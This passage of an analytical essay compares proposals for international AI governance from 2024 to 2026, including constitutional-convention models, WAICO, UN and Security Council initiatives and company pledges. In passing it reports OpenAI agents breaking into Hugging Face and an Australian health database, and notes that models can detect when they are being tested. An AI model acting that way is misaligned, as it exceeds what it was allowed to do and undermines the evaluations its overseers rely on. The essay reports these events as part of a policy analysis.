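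Votes in the assembly would at first depend on population and national income, according to *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, a text from June 2024. The first seven states would get temporary economic and political advantages. The assembly's mandate would include a public-private laboratory costing more than $15 billion to build some of the world's most capable safe AI. A companion text, *Harnessing AI*, adds global safety standards and the enforcement of bans on unsafe development.

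In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi argues that the approval of the five countries with a Security Council veto is very important and perhaps essential, but should come at the end of the process, because requiring it at the start would give each of them the power to stop everything. This is a reasonable lesson to draw from the Baruch Plan. But leaving approval until the end means the organisers could spend years on a charter before finding out whether the countries that build frontier AI would accept it.

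In the spring of 2024, Guerreschi wrote in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* that he was close to gathering five to seven states. The June text reported talks with several governments, especially in Africa, and formal interest from a regional organisation with more than thirty members. None of these texts names a government that had joined. The organisers had planned their first conference for March 2024 and later announced a first summit for June, then November, then the spring of 2025.

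### Mistakes about 1787 and 1946

Guerreschi and Savio get several historical facts wrong, and some of the mistakes affect their argument. They write that nine of the thirteen state legislatures had to ratify the Constitution, but specially elected conventions ratified it, which is much of why Americans who had opposed the Constitution accepted it as law. A charter ratified only by governments or parliaments would lack this kind of consent. China has no free national elections, so it could not easily supply it.

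Guerreschi and Savio also say the Philadelphia convention lasted two months, as long as Guerreschi's assembly would have sat in Geneva, but it lasted almost four. The delegates spent most of their first seven weeks on how to divide the votes in Congress, so an assembly that took equally long would have had little more than a week left for everything else. In a less serious error, they place the Annapolis meeting of 1786 nine years after the Articles of Confederation came into force. It took place five years after, and they may have counted from 1777, when Congress approved the text.

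Their account of 1946 is more misleading. They write that the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a multilateral agency free of the great-power veto, through the Baruch and Gromyko plans. Only the United States offered to give up the veto, and it did so while it alone had the bomb. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto and proposed a ban on atomic weapons that national governments would enforce. The mistake makes it look as if the two rivals had agreed on the principle and quarrelled only over details.

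### What the world federalists asked of the United Nations

The World Federalist Movement, founded in 1947, still works for a democratic world federation and has a working group on AI. The group's chair, the former Airbus executive Robert Whitfield, argues in *Engaging with AI Global Governance* that AI governance will be effective only if it is truly global.

The working group asked the UN for much less than a federation. In a proposal for the Pact for the Future, a declaration that governments adopted in September 2024, the World Federalist Movement called for a world conference on AI governance in 2025 that would include other groups as well as governments. States would then appoint negotiators to write a UN framework convention on AI. The convention would be an ordinary treaty, and the proposal does not include a body in which member states could be outvoted.

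The movement named the UN's climate convention and its Convention on the Law of the Sea as precedents. The sea convention goes further, since it sends many disputes to compulsory settlement and puts deep-seabed mining under an international authority. But negotiations lasted from 1973 to 1982, the convention came into force only in 1994, and the United States has never joined.

Governments agreed in 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI instead. The One World Trust, a British charity that Whitfield also chairs, calls the process "far too slow" in *AI Global Governance*. The working group had also been an observer since January 2023 on the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. At its November 2025 congress, the movement backed global regulation of AI and endorsed a new Global AI Governance Alliance, according to Democracy Without Borders' *World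 federalists champion broad agenda for global change*. It also supported a conference to review the UN Charter, although any permanent member of the Security Council could block the result.

In *Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI*, the World Federalist Movement says it wants world institutions only for problems that countries cannot deal with adequately alone, and that states should stay sovereign in "essentially internal" matters. The phrase resembles the domestic-jurisdiction clause of the UN Charter and has the same weakness. Training a model in Texas for American customers is an internal matter until the model escapes or somebody uses it to attack another country.

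### Parts of the 1787 model that could carry over

The rule that nine states could start without the others is easy to copy, because most large treaties already take effect after a set number of ratifications and bind only the states that ratify. But a threshold such as 65% counts countries regardless of what they control. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States had produced 36% and refused to ratify, but the others passed the mark when Russia ratified in November 2004. A charter for AI could similarly require ratification by countries with a set share of the world's computing power. But if the United States has 75% of that power, any threshold above 25% would give it a veto.

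A charter could also copy the US Constitution's list of powers. Guerreschi's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI"* limits the organisation to powers that could not reliably be left to states, communities or individuals. But his plans cover digital communications as well as AI, and he and Savio also want the organisation to commit to achieving universal literacy, primary education and internet access within a few years. They hope to extend the model later to climate change, peace and social equity. Brutus, the Anti-Federalist who feared that Congress would stretch its listed powers, would have objected to plans this broad even before the assembly met.

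The compromise of 1787 between large and small states might help as well. Guerreschi gives no formula for allocating votes. If half the votes depended on population and half on national income, and every country joined, China would have about 17% of the votes and the United States about 15%. He intends the extra weight for rich and populous countries to last only until poorer ones catch up in literacy and internet access. The United States could therefore be outvoted from the first day and would have less influence later.

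Law that applies directly to companies made the American union a federation, and the European Union shows that separate nations can adopt it. It works in Europe because national judges are willing to rule against their own governments, which Chinese judges are not free to do in matters the Communist Party considers important. Guerreschi and Savio do not say who would punish a company that broke the charter, so it is unclear whether they are proposing a federation or a supranational agency that would give orders to states.

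### Parts with no counterpart

The strongest states were at the Philadelphia convention. Virginia's delegates wrote the first draft, and only Rhode Island, one of the smallest states, stayed away. According to the 1790 census, the first nine states to ratify had about 57% of the thirteen states' population. Virginia and New York ratified within weeks, which raised the share to about 88%. The new government could therefore tax and recruit most Americans almost from the beginning. It could also threaten to cut off Rhode Island's trade, but a group of small and middle-sized countries could not put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

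The thirteen states also had a Congress, which endorsed the convention, and shared debts that gave them all a stake in the result. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that Congress is the United Nations, and both superpowers belong to it. Guerreschi proposes to work outside the Security Council at first, because its veto would stop him and because he thinks it has lost much of its authority. But this leaves his assembly without the backing of a body to which the absent countries already have obligations.

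The delegates in Philadelphia were designing a general government, so they could exchange concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Southern states accepted federal control of commerce in return for concessions on slavery. An AI charter covers one subject, so it offers fewer such exchanges. The shared laboratory would give the organisers something to offer, but mainly to countries without a frontier laboratory of their own. A single-subject institution is also much less frightening than a world government, so supporters of the analogy have to decide how closely to follow the 1787 model.

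The Constitution had no provision on secession, and it took a civil war to settle whether states could leave. Guerreschi and Savio do not address withdrawal either, although their other texts provide for regular reviews of the charter. The omission is more serious for a shared AI laboratory than for most treaties, because a country that left could keep a copy of the model and the researchers who know how it works, whereas a country that leaves a joint satellite company cannot take the satellites.

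### A charter that covers a tenth of the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, April 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15%. The United Nations scientific panel gave the same percentages in 2026, probably from the same data. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* cites a newer estimate, from a forecasting essay, that Europe has 5% of the world's computing power. The estimates may not be strictly comparable, but together they roughly indicate how much computing power different groups of countries could control.

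| Countries that ratify | Computing power inside the charter |
|---|---|
| All except the United States, China and Europe | about 5% |
| All except the United States and China | about 10% |
| All except the United States | about 25% |
| All except China | about 85% |

Even if every other country ratified the charter, about 90% of the recorded computing power would remain outside it. These figures come from an incomplete survey and record where machines are located, not who owns them. A charter could also reach American companies through the data centres they run in member countries. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that a ban on dangerous training would miss most of the places where such training could happen.

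Guerreschi and Savio answer that the participating states would still gain leverage over the superpowers in trade and safety regulation, and that the charter would stay open as an alternative that everyone might eventually join. The June text adds that members would gain industrial AI and more control over their own digital systems, and would bargain better with other AI alliances.

This argument has some force, since the members could include the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a study published by an Oxford research group, finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that these countries could call leading researchers home and pool specialised data. But the 87 include people who were born in France or India and now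 work in California, so the figure is better evidence of whom a joint laboratory might recruit than of what its members can do today. The United States can also restrict exports of Dutch machines that contain American parts, and many of the countries that have something to withhold depend on American military protection.

Bargaining power could win the members better prices, access to models or a seat at a later negotiation. It would reduce the danger from a laboratory in another country only once they used it to get safety rules accepted there. Meanwhile, the members' own laboratory could increase the danger. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, the risk usually rises as more teams compete, and Guerreschi wants this laboratory to lead the world or share the lead. He proposes keeping it partly dependent on the superpowers' supply chains to encourage cooperation. That may help,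 but it would also give the superpowers a way to slow the laboratory down.

The International Criminal Court, which Guerreschi cites, may be the best precedent for starting without the great powers. Small and middle-sized countries pushed for the court in the 1990s, and the World Federalist Movement coordinated the campaign groups that supported them. In 1998, 120 states voted for its founding treaty, which took effect in 2002 despite opposition from the United States and China. The court has tried warlords and former officials, but it can generally try citizens of non-member countries only for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States has also imposed sanctions on its judges and prosecutors. An AI charter built the same way could regulate what an American company did in member countries, much as the EU already does, but not what it did in its laboratory at home.

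### The Coalition turns to Washington and Beijing

In July 2024, Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* launched a group that would bring together campaign organisations and then states to found a "global federal intergovernmental organization" for AI. The coalition's ten member organisations include the World Federalist Movement's working group and PauseAI, which campaigns to stop developing the most powerful systems.

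At first the Coalition kept the 1787 model. In January, Guerreschi (2025) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that nobody could rely on the United States and China to define the treaty. He argued that outsiders could not judge the progress of their talks until the two published a text, and that other states would then reject strict bans and inspections they had not helped to write. He wanted an assembly in which powerful countries had more say but did not decide alone.

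A funding application from about the same time, Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, shows the plan beginning to change. Its first goal is to persuade heads of state, especially those of China and the United States, and its second is to gather other states. It lists a lack of support from the superpowers first among the likely causes of failure. It also raises the estimated cost of the shared laboratory from $15 billion or more, the figure in the June 2024 text, to several hundred billion dollars, which few groups of middle-sized countries could afford.

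By the end of 2025 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was reporting a "strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". It had written a 356-page memo profiling people who might influence President Trump, including Vice President Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, Altman and Pope Leo XIV. In its latest account, from autumn 2026, the Coalition calls Trump "the bottleneck" and describes private consultations in Washington on a treaty led by the United States and China. It claims working channels to four of the twelve people it considers most important. The Coalition is very small, with $70,000 in donations listed for its work so far, so its change of course is weak evidence of what governments will do.

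Guerreschi explains the change in an appeal for funds written in early 2026, which says that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter without the United States and China. He thinks President Xi Jinping is unlikely to join a treaty led by others and Trump certainly would not, so "it is all in the hands of two men." This view fairly reflects where the computing power is, but in adopting it he abandons the claim that seven small states could start the process and leave the superpowers for later.

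Most of what Guerreschi took from the Philadelphia convention would be of little use in a treaty between two countries. Neither member could form a majority against the other, so they would not need weighted votes, and a 65% threshold would require both to ratify. The result would look more like the two-power agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted. Guerreschi still says a treaty would be good only if it both prevented superintelligence and reduced the global concentration of power. His January 2025 warning applies here, since other states would again face strict rules written by two governments. The Coalition says its memo describes ways of negotiating and enforcing the treaty that would prevent this, but once the superpowers had agreed, other countries would have little left to bargain with.

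### A convention on Washington's terms

A working note from Forethought, the Oxford group that also studied the Intelsat model, also proposes a convention, but with the United States in charge at the start. The convention would respond to an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when this period had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel made that decision, and to call a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft several treaties, on subjects such as new weapons, resources in space, the legal status of possibly conscious AI and the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers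 and police.

The note compares its proposal to the founding of the United Nations, and accepts that the American government would probably make the final decisions. It considers giving other countries more power but judges this much less feasible. A month's pause would do the United States little harm if its lead was longer than that, and might avoid sabotage, theft of its models or an attack by a frightened rival. The delegates would also know more about the danger than governments do today, and could use AI to help deliberate.

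The note itself raises the obvious objection that the treaties might soon become worthless because the United States would be too powerful for anyone to enforce them. It replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, or that the parties could agree to continue AI development only as a joint project. The second reply is better, because a joint project would give the other parties some control before the American lead became decisive. A reader commented that governments might also wait for an explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up slowly.

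A month is very little time for so many subjects. Forethought expects governments to do much of the drafting beforehand, once they know a convention is coming. But the delegates of 1787 had Virginia's draft and still argued all summer.

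## How governments have divided over an AI institution, 2025–2026

No constitutional convention for AI had met by late 2026, so governments argued about AI governance in existing bodies. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's opening debate that September, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). None of the main proposals would have let an international body overrule its members. Governments disagreed about weaker arrangements, and often about whether to create an institution at all.

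### The American refusal

When the UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, members disagreed over whether to centralise the rules or leave them to national governments, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that the United States rejected all attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Lexington Institute's approving commentary, *Kratsios On AI*, interpreted this to mean that there was no way the UN would dictate American policy.

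The Trump administration refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice President Vance warned against over-regulation. Britain also refused, but ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* gives different reasons, mainly that the text was unclear about global governance and did not address national security. A year later in New Delhi, however, the United States joined China and 84 other countries in endorsing a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity.

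Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk, he said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". A News quoted him as saying that even international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

Kratsios's main reason was self-government. He said that American legislators would regulate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. This is close to Robert Dahl's point that voters lose control when decisions move to an international body. The argument would be more persuasive if Congress had used the control Kratsios wanted it to keep. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the Chinese law scholar Jianyun Huang observes that the United States relies on state laws, sector-specific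 rules and voluntary commitments, with no federal framework in prospect.

Kratsios also said that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". A former OECD official responds in IPS Journal that governments should give an AI body the expertise and budget it needs. Kratsios has a point, since most states cannot assess the leading models. But even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so Washington cannot be sure it understands the technology either.

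Trump had given a blunter reason the day before, when he told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence, by which he meant AI in general, wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a large lead lets a developer take precautions. A government that believes it is far ahead therefore has less to fear from limits than one that is barely ahead, unless it expects the limits to outlast its lead.

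### China's organisation in Shanghai

China wants a new institution, though not clearly one that would regulate AI. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 but did not get formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) adds that it operates outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing.

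Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, which are often at odds with Washington, but also Brazil and Indonesia, which have good relations with both sides. None of the other founders named in the reports is a leading developer of frontier AI.

WAICO's members are legally bound by the treaty that created it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. A month before the signing, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called it a "platform" for cooperation on innovation and common development. These aims would suit an organisation that trains engineers and holds conferences at least as well as one that inspects laboratories. On the evidence so far, WAICO is a treaty body whose purpose is coordination.

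Huang, writing eight days after the signing, proposes a much stronger WAICO that would set binding safety standards for high-risk civilian AI and monitor members' compliance. Advanced countries would pay into a technology-transfer fund, and members would share a pool of computing power. A framework convention would come first and detailed protocols later, because members with different interests often deadlock. Huang also wants states to have equal standing in the main assembly, to give poorer countries leverage. If that assembly decided by majority, its small members could outvote China. These are a scholar's proposals, and China has not committed to them.

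China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that "certain major Powers" were using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and called for open-source models and wider cooperation. He also wanted technology giants to submit to law and public oversight. His main complaint was about access to AI, and an organisation for sharing it, such as WAICO, could help with that. But WAICO would do little about a race between Chinese and American laboratories unless it also gained some power over the Chinese ones.

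Brookings (2026) interprets the summer's meetings as a sign that China wants to build an alternative structure for AI governance while the UN's own forum advances. Having two structures could give poorer countries more help to choose from, but it could also let each superpower work through the forum where it has more support.

### What Finland and Norway asked for

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published the most widely supported request for an institution to deal with frontier AI. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why some accounts gave the number of countries as 22. The other 18 countries, besides Finland and Norway, were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland,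 Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The signatories made three requests:

- They asked companies to adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
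- They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise.
- They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) overstated the Call in reporting that it demanded "binding international government oversight". The Call asks governments only to explore an institution, and it uses "mandatory" only for the testing that companies should adopt. It does not ask for a treaty, though enabling verification would probably require one if inspectors were to have a right of entry. It also does not propose that the institution could outvote a state or give orders to a company.

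Agreed thresholds would commit states to more than most declarations do. States could agree, for example, to meet as soon as tests showed that a model could do most AI research without human help. They would then avoid a quarrel over whether to meet, but would still have to decide what to do. The government whose company had crossed the threshold would have an advantage and could refuse to give it up. The test results might also be unreliable, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

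The former OECD official writing in IPS Journal wants the institution to have mandatory risk registers and an emergency mechanism. The official also points to a useful voting rule. Under the OECD's convention against bribery, experts assess how well each country keeps its promises, and members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so a country can't block criticism of itself. For AI, this rule would let other governments publish a finding that American or Chinese supervision was inadequate, though they would need another way to get it changed.

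Kazakhstan signed both the Call and the agreement founding WAICO, so governments did not have to choose between them. The Call's first signatories did not include the United States, China, France, Britain, Japan, India or Brazil.

Nobel laureates and other experts, not governments, drew up the Rome Declaration, which some people cite beside the Call. They wrote it at the Vatican and announced it on 16 July 2026, the day of the signing in Shanghai (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). The text of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI, supported by verification and outside evaluations. It asks only for research and dialogue on "new institutional pathways" and does not name a body. The only binding law it clearly requests is a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command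 and launch systems.

### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly to consider "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He thought it was too late to call for a halt, because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake for companies. Instead, he wanted testing before release, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He compared these to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast with confidence.

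Balakrishnan also suggested that the world might need an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do in their fields. The telecommunication union mostly writes technical standards, which companies have their own reasons to follow because equipment that doesn't meet them may not connect. The IAEA, by contrast, checks whether governments are hiding nuclear activities. Controlling frontier AI would require some checks of this kind, which governments find much harder to accept than technical standards.

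Singapore's idea goes further than the Call because a framework convention would be binding. But countries could join the convention, which would set out general principles, without joining the later protocols that contain the limits. Balakrishnan presented the idea as one option to explore. He insisted that every state should have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, but he did not propose a voting rule that would give them one. President Erdogan of Türkiye also asked the Assembly for a common international legal framework.

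### The Security Council takes up loss of control

The UN Security Council, the existing international body with the strongest legal powers, held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. France used its presidency of the Council that month to call the meeting. It argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that this brings the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace.

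If the Council accepted that argument and found a threat to the peace, it could, without a new charter, order every UN member to restrict dangerous AI, much as it ordered them in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The order would need the consent of the United States and China, and Kratsios had just made clear to the meeting that the United States would refuse.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that no single actor should dominate AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The meeting was about whether companies have too much power, but IPS Journal complains that, apart from the governments' own representatives, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry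 and nobody spoke from the Global South or civil society.

The UN's own new forum is far more inclusive but has no power over anyone. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 170 countries sent representatives, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), and Guterres later said that 111 of them had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report there. It then published a brief on AI agents in September, which used the Hugging Face attack as an example, and another in November on countries' capacity to test models in their own languages. This coordination is probably useful, because governments that disagree about the danger have little basis for a treaty.

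### What Washington and Beijing agreed to discuss

After a summit between Trump and President Xi on 25 September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal on incidents. That description is fair, because agreeing to talk does not limit what either side may build.

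It could still help stop either government from mistaking the other's runaway AI agents for deliberate sabotage. But the company running the agents would have to notice what they were doing and tell its own government at once, and in July OpenAI didn't notice in time.

### Pledges for companies, in Washington and Paris

The White House accord of 29 September was an American alternative to both regulation and international rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Foreign governments have no part in the accord, so if an auditor warned of a danger to another country, that country would have no right to hear the warning or act on it.

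Macron gathered his own signatures on 9 November in a meeting held partly by video. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. More leaders and companies signed over the next two weeks.

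In the Paris Call, companies promise to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down the models they control, even during training and internal use. Including internal use matters because the summer's break-ins began in internal tests. Governments and companies promise a common framework for evaluating models, with results in a standard format and a public collection of the findings that are safe to publish. Governments will also provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

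The promises are weaker where they involve international authority. Companies are to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", consistent with existing arrangements. The signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement.

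CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they did not oppose all voluntary pledges.

Macron's suggestion that companies must accept the principles before selling in a market would add a penalty. But France could hardly close its market alone, because the European Union controls trade policy. The principles are also so general that a company could accept them and gain access without changing much. Requiring companies to pass a specified outside evaluation would work better. The EU can already keep models that break its AI Act off the market, so Europe would gain most by persuading other large markets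 to do the same. If Europe acted alone, it would face the American retaliation that Trump has already threatened over its competition fines.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, wants every country to act in this way at once. He asks governments to license the development of AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. None of these measures requires an international institution. A country with a large market could use them very effectively, but one with a small market might lose access to the products.

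### Barbados and the next Secretary-General

In Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop his risk management framework within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that could not manage these alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted openness about near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

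His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had already described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. That makes it a voluntary standard. It is also hard to see how the "independent oversight" would work, because without a treaty an overseer could examine a model only where a company or a government allowed it.

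The summit's Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Funding would narrow that gap more than a charter would, and it would be easier to agree on. The United States sent a senior diplomat to the summit even though it opposes global governance.

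Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will inherit his one-year deadline. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of successor as critical for AI governance. Four candidates made their case in public sessions that began in April. One of them, Rafael Grossi, runs the IAEA, the agency that many AI proposals take as their model. The UN had still not chosen anyone when the Barbados summit closed, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The General Assembly appoints a candidate recommended by the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. The United States would probably veto anyone who campaigned openly for a binding AI authority.

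### Countries that carry the risk without building the models

When asked in an interview in Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch", required as a condition of sale, that would let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency.

A small country can put the switch in a contract if the company wants its business. But the switch would stop only the service that Barbados had bought, not an agent that attacked the bank from a laboratory in California. Compensation would depend on a court that the company had to obey. UN News reports Mottley's complaint that small states often have no chance to share their views on rules that affect them.

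Kratsios's advice that each country should regulate for its own people is hard to follow when the AI company is abroad. On the day he spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database there. Australia can pass any AI law it likes, but it had no right to send inspectors into OpenAI's laboratory, as the United States could do by law. If sovereignty means final authority over one's own territory, Australia's sovereignty suffered too.

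The American government would presumably reply that its police and courts can deal with companies that cause harm abroad, as Kratsios said existing law enforcement could deal with harmful uses. That may be enough after an ordinary break-in, but it is much less reassuring when the harm could be irreversible, or when the government is trying to win an AI race and so does not want to restrain a company.

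International law already provides a partial answer. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington state from the fumes of a smelter in British Columbia. Canada and the United States, the injured party, had agreed to let the tribunal decide. A similar agreement for AI could require governments to report escapes, preserve the records and pay for damage abroad. It would address much of Mottley's complaint without giving anyone authority over how Americans develop AI.

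The principle that everyone affected should have a say would support a larger role for countries such as Barbados. However, exposure to harm does not by itself justify a right to outvote the country where the AI work takes place. The American argument is strong against a world regulator that would let governments unaccountable to their own people overrule elected ones, but weak against a treaty with narrow duties, because a state that freely signs one is exercising its sovereignty.

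### What the major powers have offered to accept

| Initiative | Backers | Legal form | New legal duty for the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including both | Soft law | None |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 countries, including China | Treaty creating an intergovernmental body | Duties of membership for China; no announced limit on its models |
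| Call for Control, September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission | Soft law that asks states to explore an institution | None |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Both | Talks and an incident channel | None announced |
| UN framework convention | Suggested by Singapore | Binding treaty, if states negotiated one | Only if they joined |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Soft law | None |
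| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders of states and governments, and 11 AI leaders | Soft law | None |
| Guterres's framework, November 2026 | Proposed by the UN Secretary-General | Soft law | None |

As of late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly offered to accept a limit on its own frontier AI that another state could inspect or enforce. They came closest to agreeing on any limit in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, and it did not specify how either country could check the other's compliance. A treaty of the kind the Rome Declaration requests would make it a legal duty. This might be the easiest binding rule to agree on, since neither government wants to let a machine start a nuclear war.

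Under Biden, the United States also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it is not bound to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it. The Trump administration's statements at the UN make ratification unlikely. China has shown through WAICO that it is willing to join a new organisation that it hosts and largely designed, but it has not shown that it would accept an unfavourable decision from such an organisation.

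The European Union's members have gone furthest. They are already bound by AI rules that a majority can change over a minority's objections, and many of them also signed the Call. Most of them would give up little by accepting checks on frontier laboratories, because nearly all of those laboratories are in other countries.
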